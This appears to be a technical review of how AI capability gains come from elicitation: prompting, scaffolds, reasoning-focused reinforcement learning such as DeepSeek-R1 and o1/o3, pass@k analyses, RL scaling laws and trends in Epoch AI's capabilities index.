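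METR concluded that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has trained a model competently for agent work, though it called the evidence inconclusive. Its later finding that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own scaffolds fits that conclusion. However, some scaffolds lowered performance: two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model.

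### Chain-of-thought prompts after developers trained models to reason

Developers have since built chain of thought into post-training, and the prompts that once produced large gains now often do little. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), Cheng, Pan and colleagues compared prompts that contain worked examples with a simple instruction to reason step by step. On GSM8K and MATH, the examples helped older or weaker models, including LLaMA2-7B, but not recent ones such as Qwen2.5-72B. Replacing half the text of the examples with "XXX" reduced Qwen2.5-72B's performance little or not at all.

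Worked examples had seemed to help partly because of how answers were graded. Common test software took the last number in a reply as the answer, but models given only an instruction often put the answer inside a box command, so the software sometimes picked the wrong number. The examples led the models to write answers in the expected form, which raised scores without improving their reasoning. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the software, the plain instruction scored higher than the examples.

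Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, show how large this effect can be. They gave models one to 16 worked examples and extracted their answers to GSM8K problems in two ways. One method looked for a number after the fixed marker used in the examples. The other asked the model to state its final answer as a single number.

| Worked examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed marker | Qwen2.5-7B, asked for a number | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed marker | Llama-3.1-8B, asked for a number |
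|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% | 10.6% | 78.0% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 85.8% | 51.6% | 79.0% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% | 72.9% | 80.2% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 86.4% | 78.4% | 79.8% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% | 78.8% | 79.3% |

Adding examples increases the amount of elicitation without changing the model's weights. With the fixed marker, Qwen's score climbs from almost zero to 81%, like the curves that people call emergent. When the model states its answer separately, the curve is flat. This is the clearest case in the prompting literature of a sharp gain from elicitation that is an artifact of scoring. The mechanism differs from pⁿ, in which the scoring rule magnifies a small improvement. Here the extra examples taught the models a format, and their mathematics stayed about the same.

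Other gains in the same experiment remained after the extraction method changed. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score of Llama, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to 81.4%, but added only about 2 points for Qwen and for Mathstral, which was specialised for mathematics. Mathstral scored 83.8% when given only the problem, but at most 74.2% when also given worked examples from the dataset. Pushkin and colleagues think that copying the examples' style distracts such models. They warn that researchers who use this weakened baseline will overestimate the benefit of new methods, which would also inflate any compute-equivalent gain calculated from that baseline.

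Neither study tested models that had gone through reasoning-focused reinforcement learning. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer, testing models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, most of them trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Chain-of-thought prompts improved accuracy in 72% of its comparisons. On the 2024 AIME math competition, worked examples raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 3 of 30 problems (10%) to 13 (43.3%).

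The prompt may have been fixing a fault here rather than unlocking reasoning. The model stopped to recheck itself an average of 414 times per problem without the examples and fewer than three times with them. Some of the replies without the examples may never have reached an answer. The baselines are also suspiciously low, such as the smallest model's 5.7% on school mathematics. Prompting could also lower scores. An 8-billion-parameter model fell from 36.7% to 3.3% on the AIME when prompted to think step by step.

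Results for more recent models are mixed. On programming tasks, *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found that the benefit of such prompts shrank or reversed in newer GPT models but stayed stable or grew in newer Qwen models. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) reports that, at one difficulty level of a spatial reasoning test, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. At the hardest level, most models lost points, partly because they produced reasoning in place of a correctly formatted answer. The share of Mistral-7B's replies in a valid format fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

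Reasoning still helps. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off R1's built-in reasoning lowered its average score on instruction-following benchmarks from 86.2% to 80.8%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs dropped from 65.7% to 49.0%. Because these models reason without being prompted to, a test of prompts alone would find a small elicitation gap and miss the benefit that earlier users had to obtain through prompting.

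### Algorithms whose gains grow with compute

Research on pretraining methods, where progress is often measured as a compute-equivalent gain, found a similar dependence on scale. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made language-model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigated the sources of that gain. It replaced the single number with a function f(C), defined so that a new algorithm using computation C/f(C) matches the old one using C.

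For most changes since 2017, f(C) was nearly constant and small. One combination of changes would have given a gain of 21.7 if the separate gains had multiplied, but it gave 7.9. Davidson and colleagues had suspected that combining techniques would bring diminishing returns, but had too little data to check.

The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older neural network design that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. This gain grew with compute, from about 8 times at one level of loss to 29 times at a lower level, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it to 77 times at the compute developers used in 2017. Developers also corrected how they divide compute between model size and data, which matters more in larger models. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gains Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured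 on a logarithmic scale.

A single invention can therefore look like years of steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an example in which developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then only scale them up. If the Transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold by 2025, a comparison with the old baseline shows a further tenfold "algorithmic" improvement, although nobody has improved the algorithm. In the chain-of-thought example, by contrast, years of gradual scaling appear as one sudden gain from a prompt. In both cases, the date a gain appears is a poor guide to when its causes arose.

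This evidence is limited because Gundlach and colleagues trained models of only 1.6 to 29 million parameters and extrapolated a long way from them. Josephson (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* from a literature review and tests on a 165-million-parameter model, but his team did not study chain of thought or post-training. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research organisation Forethought considers it "deeply uncertain" whether reinforcement learning on reasoning depends on scale in the same way.

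For prompting, however, Wei and colleagues' thresholds show that f(C) varies. Where a technique hurts small models, f(C) is below 1, and it crosses 1 at the threshold. The later results suggest that it can fall back towards 1 once developers have trained the technique into their models. A figure such as "9 times" applies to one technique, on one benchmark, for models of one size and generation.

Forecasters often ignore this dependence on scale for convenience. The economic model *GATE* (2025) treats better algorithms as extra "effective compute", which hides any such dependence, according to its documentation. If the dependence is strong, elicitation can only draw on capabilities that existing models have built up, and gains would eventually run out unless developers kept increasing scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a model of this kind but also offers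 another explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large training runs because compute was growing, and under a fixed budget they might have found ones that make better use of small runs.

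## Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning: added ability, latent ability or more computation per answer

Asking for step-by-step reasoning does little for many recent models, because developers now train models to reason unprompted. This training has produced some of the largest jumps since late 2024. Unlike a new scaffold, it proceeds in thousands of small steps, so developers can track the score during training and see whether the gain was sudden. Trained models also write much longer answers, and some of the gain comes from that extra computation.

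### The training loop

The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training began from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage of fine-tuning on worked solutions. Each training step had four parts:

1. The system drew 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic whose answers a program can check.
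2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, 512 in all, with some randomness so that the answers differed.
3. A program checked each answer by fixed rules. It compared a mathematical result with the known solution, or ran code against a set of tests. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did putting the reasoning and the answer in their assigned places.
4. The system compared each answer with the others to the same question, then adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

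DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. The comparison in the last part uses a simple formula:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and all earn the same reward for format, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every answer's reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

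On any one question, the training loop can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%. Training on easier questions may raise these odds, since the model uses the same weights for every question.

The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the run's compute at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute.

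### Gradual in training, abrupt at release

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, which has only whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the 10,400 training steps, with scale fixed throughout. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the report published in Nature, describes a progressive improvement during which answers grew steadily longer.

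The model mastered easier problems first. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the three easiest of its five levels quickly reached 90 to 95%. Accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4, and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. An average over many problems can hide sharp rises on single problems if they happen at different times, so some skills may have improved suddenly even if the benchmark curve is smooth.

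DeepSeek does report one jump in the curve, at step 8,200, when it doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The change made both the score and the average answer length jump. The model's use of the word "wait", a sign that it is rechecking its work, also spiked after about step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as evidence that the model learns different forms of reflection at particular stages. The longer limit may have contributed to the spike, because rechecking makes answers longer.

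Users saw a much more abrupt change. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has the same base model as DeepSeek-R1 but conventional post-training, and scores 39.2% on the AIME. DeepSeek-R1, released a month later, adds further training stages to the reinforcement learning method and scores 79.8%. DeepSeek's staff had watched the score climb over thousands of training steps.

The 15.6% also seems to be a low starting point, because conventional post-training alone raised the score to 39.2%, more than a third of the way to R1-Zero's. Some of R1-Zero's early gain may have come from learning the answer format, as with the worked examples on GSM8K.

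The test problems may also have leaked into pretraining, since the base model's data run to July 2024, after the AIME. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but concedes that this misses paraphrases. A Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cutoff is a better check. V3 scores 43.2% on it and R1-Zero scores 88.1%. This gain is just as large as the one on the AIME, so leaked questions can't explain most of the AIME gain.

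Gains were much smaller where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning, as in software repair, which it hardly trained on because repairs take so long to check. R1 solves 49.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for V3. Longer answers alone evidently don't produce a large jump on every kind of task.

### The gain from longer answers

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of answer length in OpenAI's models. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published two graphs of AIME accuracy, one against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover roughly a hundredfold range, but OpenAI left off the numbers.

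Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more training. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute. Ten times as much inference compute multiplies the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, by about four, while ten times as much reinforcement learning multiplies them by about two. A later OpenAI graph of the training of o1 and its successor o3 shows accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as compute increases 10,000-fold, which is again about a doubling of the odds for each tenfold increase.

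Ord had also compared a base model with the reasoning model made from it. At equal answer length, reinforcement learning brought a notable but modest gain. The gain was much larger when the model used chains of thought about 30 times as long, which reinforcement learning had enabled it to use well. By the odds rule, 30 times as many tokens would raise a score from 20% to about 66%.

The R1-Zero results fit this account, since the score jumped when DeepSeek allowed longer answers. But training was important too, because it taught the model to use the longer chains. The two effects multiply, so the gain can't be divided between them. Ord also had to read his slopes from a few graphs that OpenAI chose to publish, mostly for a single competition.

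More reinforcement learning still improves performance at a fixed answer length. Training o3 took about ten times as much reinforcement learning as training o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3. Ord finds a similar threefold difference between o3 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

### What o3 paid for its score

A score that depends on inference compute costs money to reach. The best-known early example is o3's result on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier ARC Prize benchmark of puzzles on coloured grids. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, at roughly $20 per puzzle. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model earlier that year, had scored about 5%. With 172 times as much compute, o3 scored 87.5%, which would cost over $3,000 per puzzle at the same price per token.

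This looks like a jump of 70 to 80 points within a year, but the upper part of the curve is nearly flat when plotted against cost, rising 12 points for a 172-fold increase in cost. The odds of success rose by a factor of 2.2, whereas an increase of about 22 times would be expected from Ord's rate for inference compute. The extra compute went into making 1,024 attempts per puzzle instead of six, which seems to be a less effective use of compute than longer reasoning. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the puzzles that o3 still failed at the lower setting were also the hardest.

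There is no comparable curve between GPT-4o and o3, because the two models differ in more than inference compute. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles. The first 70 points therefore combine the effects of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and practice at this type of puzzle.

### Many attempts by an untrained model

If the training loop strengthens what a model already does occasionally, the base model should also be able to solve the same problems, given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, then

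pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Researchers compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already had some fine-tuning. With one attempt per problem, the trained versions scored higher, in some cases by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

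Further training widened this difference. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The trained models more reliably solved some problems that the base model could already solve, but stopped solving others altogether. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's reasoning, which suggests that it could have written that reasoning itself. They conclude that current training of this kind doesn't give a model new reasoning abilities.

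A model can also reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. To rule this out, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that each model had solved. On the AIME, the base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model did so for 4 of 6. This supports their interpretation, but the sample is tiny. Programming provides better evidence because guesses almost never pass a full set of tests, and the pattern there was the same.

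Pass@256 is a scoring rule too, and it shrinks gains that pass@1 shows in full. Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time and training raises this to 80%. Pass@1 rises by 79 points, while pass@256 rises by only 8, from 92% to 100%, although almost every practical use of the model has changed. To benefit from the base model's 1%, someone has to run it hundreds of times and recognise the right answer. So the result shows that much of the ability was latent, meaning the weights could already produce the solution, but the gain is still real.

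### Cases where training seems to add something

Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would take a model beyond its base model. The runs they studied were small. One of the programming models was trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. R1-Zero's base model also has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest one they tested.

They did find that distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger model, raised pass@k at every k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of the base model's ability, guides the model on them with a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. These results counter the claim that training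 can't extend a model's range, but the new reasoning may have come from the teacher and not from reinforcement learning.

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can discover strategies comes from runs that seemed to be failing. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to write small programs for an artificial puzzle. The share of its programs that passed every test stayed low for a long time, then surged. The same pattern appeared on bouncing-ball simulation tasks and with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Someone who stopped the run during the plateau would have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

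Under all-or-nothing scoring, a program that passes 9 of 10 tests gets no credit, so a metric artifact is an obvious possible explanation for a sudden jump. The pass rate on individual tests would show whether the model was getting closer to a full solution during the plateau. But when the training reward is also all-or-nothing, the plateau can reflect a real lack of progress.

Suppose that a single adjustable number θ determines the probability q that the model uses a winning strategy, with q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Training moves θ in proportion to the slope of the average reward, which is q(1 − q). The success rate then changes at a speed proportional to

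q² × (1 − q)²

That speed is about 640 times higher at q = 0.5 than at q = 0.01. DeepSeek's scaling by the standard deviation reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. So a strategy that the model rarely tries should improve very slowly for a long time and then quickly. Even the logarithm of q rises about 13 times faster at 0.5 than at 0.01.

Under the metric-artifact explanation, the ability improves steadily while the scoring rule hides the progress. Here the scoring rule supplies the training signal, so it delays the progress itself. Re-scoring the answers afterwards would therefore not remove the plateau.

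### How much information the training adds

Another way to tell eliciting from teaching is to measure how much a model has to change. The NeurIPS 2025 paper *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited fine-tuning to a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Recovery reached 95% with thousands to tens of thousands.

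One hundred parameters of 32 bits each hold 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. A new skill seems unlikely to fit in that space, so the change most likely gave access to an ability already in the other weights. A logistic curve relates recovery to the number of trained parameters across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. However, the 50% recovery is an upper figure. Recovering most of the other half took roughly a hundred times as many parameters, and some of that additional performance may come from newly learned skill.

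Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. The model receives labelled examples one at a time and predicts each label before learning from it. A label that surprises the model costs many bits, and one that it expects costs few. The measure adds up these costs and subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

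EDL = (sum of the losses before each update) − n × (test loss of the final model)

Here n is the number of examples, and the result estimates how much useful information the model took from the data. Suppose that two models each see 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and both go from a loss of 1 bit per question to 0.1. One model's loss drops to 0.1 after ten questions, which gives an excess of 9 bits. The other's falls evenly over all 1,000, which gives about 450 bits. Both start and finish with the same loss, but the first model only had to learn which of its abilities to use.

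In one of the toy models by Donoway and colleagues, a task requires n distinct concepts and each example shows one at random. The model needs about n × log n examples to see them all, or roughly 120 for 30 concepts. Its learning speeds up as it nears full coverage, and it generalises only once it has seen the last concept. In this toy model, a late jump in performance is a sign that training has taught the model something new. Elicitation tends to bring its gains early, which is how the Interconnects essay explains why most of the benefit of very large fine-tuning sets comes at the start of training.

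Learning a format produces an early spike too, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. Their measure also depends on the training algorithm and was built for supervised examples with known labels. Reinforcement learning on reasoning provides only a judgment of each answer, so the formula can't be applied to R1-Zero without changes. Either method could be tested on a model trained to hide a known ability, because the correct result would be known in advance.

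Much of the evidence on short training runs and small models favours latent ability. *DeepSeek-R1* leans the same way about a much larger model, concluding that pretrained models "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". It says the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which lets the base model generate plausible solutions for training to select. The plateaus in *RL Grokking Recipe* are the main evidence against treating this as a general rule.

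### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Pretraining became predictable when researchers found formulas that link a model's loss to its scale. Similar formulas now exist for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* keeps the base model and the training data fixed, and models the score as an S-shaped function of the compute C spent on reinforcement learning:

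R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its gain, and B sets the steepness. With B = 1, a run has made 9% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid and 91% at ten times C_mid. The curve is a smooth S on a logarithmic compute axis, but on a linear axis it rises fastest at the start and then flattens, with no threshold. Curves fitted to the early part of a run closely predicted the final score. Different training methods had different ceilings.

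*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the upper plateau appears only late, far beyond the compute of most training runs. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute is a good approximation:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref)

Here C_ref is a reference amount of compute and b is the gain per unit of log compute. Both formulas fit the observed runs closely, with an average R² above 0.99. Their predictions at twice the compute were good for mathematics but varied more for programming and planning, where training is noisier. These predictions cover only one doubling, far less than the hundredfold or thousandfold ranges that matter between generations of models.

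Pretraining still matters to these curves. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared models with different pretraining losses after equal amounts of reinforcement learning, and found that a lower loss consistently went with a higher score. Scores followed pretraining loss less closely before reinforcement learning, and the relationship became tighter as the amount of reinforcement learning grew. The earlier example of chain-of-thought prompting would lead us to expect this pattern, since elicitation there also revealed ability that had built up with scale.

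Regular scaling also appears in reinforcement learning more generally. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow predictable power laws as training compute grows.

### A second kind of scale

Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning leaves the size of the pretraining run unchanged but adds two quantities that developers can increase by multiples, the compute for reinforcement learning and the compute for each answer. Most published curves show gradual change as these quantities increase. A jump appears when a company releases only the end of the curve, or when it greatly increases one of these quantities between two models.

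*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports more than a tenfold rise in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, which were announced about three months apart, and a similar rise from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. At Ord's rate, a tenfold rise lifts a score from 50% to about 67%. Growth that is smooth when plotted against the logarithm of compute can therefore look like a sudden jump when plotted against time, and this growth may have contributed to the faster progress at the frontier since 2024.

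Schaeffer and colleagues' re-scoring test is possible again on these axes, because they provide a series of related models instead of only a before and an after. The AIME gives credit only for the final number, so a sudden rise in its curves could be an artifact of the scoring. DeepSeek averages 64 attempts at each AIME problem, so anyone with the saved checkpoints could plot each problem's success rate during training. But 64 attempts would usually miss early progress on the hardest problems, which a model may solve only once in a thousand tries.

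Gains from reinforcement learning may also get more expensive. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because its starting share was so small. According to a chart from xAI, reinforcement learning for Grok 4 used about as much compute as pretraining. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from there would multiply the total cost by 5.5. Ord concludes that developers are close to the point where they can no longer scale reinforcement learning cheaply. But his slopes come from a handful of charts from 2024 and 2025, and the different ceilings in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* suggest that a better training method could change them.

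## Trends over time: whether steps in single models show in the frontier record

If post-training and longer reasoning have sped up progress since 2024, the record of the best scores over time should show it. Unlike tests of one model or scaffold, that record can show whether separate gains add up to a break in the overall trend. It is much less useful for identifying causes, because developers usually change the pretraining run, post-training, inference compute and scaffold together between releases, and outsiders cannot hold any of them fixed afterwards.

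### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Each benchmark soon stops being useful because models come to solve nearly all of it, so the index links old and new benchmarks through the models that were tested on both.

The statistical method is item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the model's capability:

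expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. Epoch AI estimates all three from the full set of results. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.3, a model with an ECI of 130 would score 5%, and models at 135, 140 and 145 would score 18%, 50% and 82%. Each 5-point gain in ECI is the same gain in capability, but the score rises by 13, 32 and 32 points. All-or-nothing scoring tends to make a benchmark's curve steep. The fit accounts for this by giving that benchmark a high steepness, so a sudden rise in its score counts as a modest rise in capability. A step in the index is therefore unlikely to come from one benchmark's scoring rule.

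The protection is incomplete. The S-shaped formula is an assumption, and it determines how large each gain looks. If most benchmarks require long chains of correct steps, a small gain in reliability per step could raise scores on all of them at once. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes the work behind the index as "just an early attempt". Its *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index.

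Epoch AI uses each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, so its index reflects fairly strong elicitation. But its trend analysis plots each model once, at its release date, so steps can appear only on those dates. If someone finds a better scaffold a year later, any gain is recorded under the original release date. A jump like that of Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench therefore can't appear as a step at the time it happened.

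### Two large steps among many small ones

The table lists every model that set a new record on the index, according to Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The rises are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Model | Release | ECI | Rise over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 |
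| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 |
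| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

Before September 2024, each new record beat the last by about one point. On 12 September OpenAI released its first two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, which scored 6.6 and 5.8 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December, o1 added 6.0 points. The frontier rose 12.7 points in six months, after rising 3.8 points in the previous 15 months. The eleven records since then have gained 1.8 points on average, and only GPT-5.5 Pro gained more than 3.

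Most of these steps are too small to trust individually, because the 90% interval around a score usually extends two or three points each way. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval runs from 142.6 to 147.3, which barely includes o1's score. The step from o1-mini to o1 is much clearer, since their intervals (133.0 to 138.0 and 140.9 to 143.7) don't overlap.

The size of a step also depends on how long the previous record stood. GPT-4 led for about a year and o1 had the second-longest lead, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median time at the top at about seven weeks. At a steady 14 points a year, a new record every seven weeks would gain 1.9 points, almost exactly the recent average, so the small steps since o1 don't indicate a slowdown. The o1 steps were large even after allowing for the wait. The old trend of about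 6 points a year would have added only 1.4 points in the twelve weeks between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini.

### A step, a steeper trend, or both

A one-time improvement would raise the frontier without changing how fast it grows afterward. A lasting change, such as a new kind of training that developers keep scaling up, would make the trend steeper. The o1 steps could be a one-time improvement or the start of a lasting change.

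Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier. In the best fit, growth rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024 and ends before the first reasoning models were released.

The early date of the bend doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. The method fits two lines that have to meet, so it can't represent a step, and a sudden rise in September pulls the bend earlier. Epoch AI's newer analysis fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, whose scores rise by 14 and 6 points a year. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the other, roughly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other in early February 2024, before any reasoning model existed.

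A dating error may have added to the effect. The older dataset lists one score for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 132.3, dated May 2024. The newer dataset lists the May version (127.2) and the September version (132.7) separately. If the older score came mainly from the September version, the frontier appeared to jump by four points several months too early.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted later models. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best for the ECI, for METR's time horizons and for a combined index of mathematics tests. In these fits, reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data can't establish that the change was sharp.

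The simplest reading is that the frontier took a step up at o1 and its trend also steepened. The step alone can't account for the later record. If growth had returned to 6 points a year after o1, the frontier would have reached about 152 by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. A steeper trend alone doesn't fit well either, because even 15.5 points a year would have added only 7.6 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and the actual gain was 12.7.

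Reasoning models may not explain all of the faster growth. Between June 2024 and February 2025, the best score among non-reasoning models rose from 130.0 to 137.6, a rate of about 11 points a year. Something else had started to speed up progress, perhaps better data or better conventional post-training.

The acceleration also wasn't universal. A single straight line best fitted the scores on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data and could easily have missed a break. The three measures that did accelerate mostly test mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Similarly, DeepSeek's models improved most on the kinds of problem that their reinforcement learning covered.

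### What developers disclose about pretraining

To attribute the o1 steps to elicitation, we would need to know that OpenAI didn't also use a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI's dataset has estimates of training compute for many models, but not for o1-preview or o1. Epoch AI inferred some of the other estimates, including GPT-4o's, from benchmark scores, so using them to explain those scores would be circular.

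The remaining estimates suggest that training compute explains only part of the record. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two years later, used 3.4×10²⁵, about 60% more. Claude scores 15.6 points higher. Grok 4 may have used nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-5 but scores 3 points lower. These estimates are very uncertain, and the range for GPT-5 alone covers a factor of ten.

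Better evidence comes from developers that release a general model and a reasoning model with the same architecture at about the same time. The index has three such pairs:

| General model | ECI | Reasoning model | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
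| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek's pair is the most informative because both models share a pretrained base. Their 6.6-point gap is as large as either of the o1 steps, so a step of that size doesn't require more pretraining. An update to R1 in May 2025 reached 142.0, bringing the total gain to almost 9 points in five months with no increase in Epoch AI's estimate of pretraining compute.

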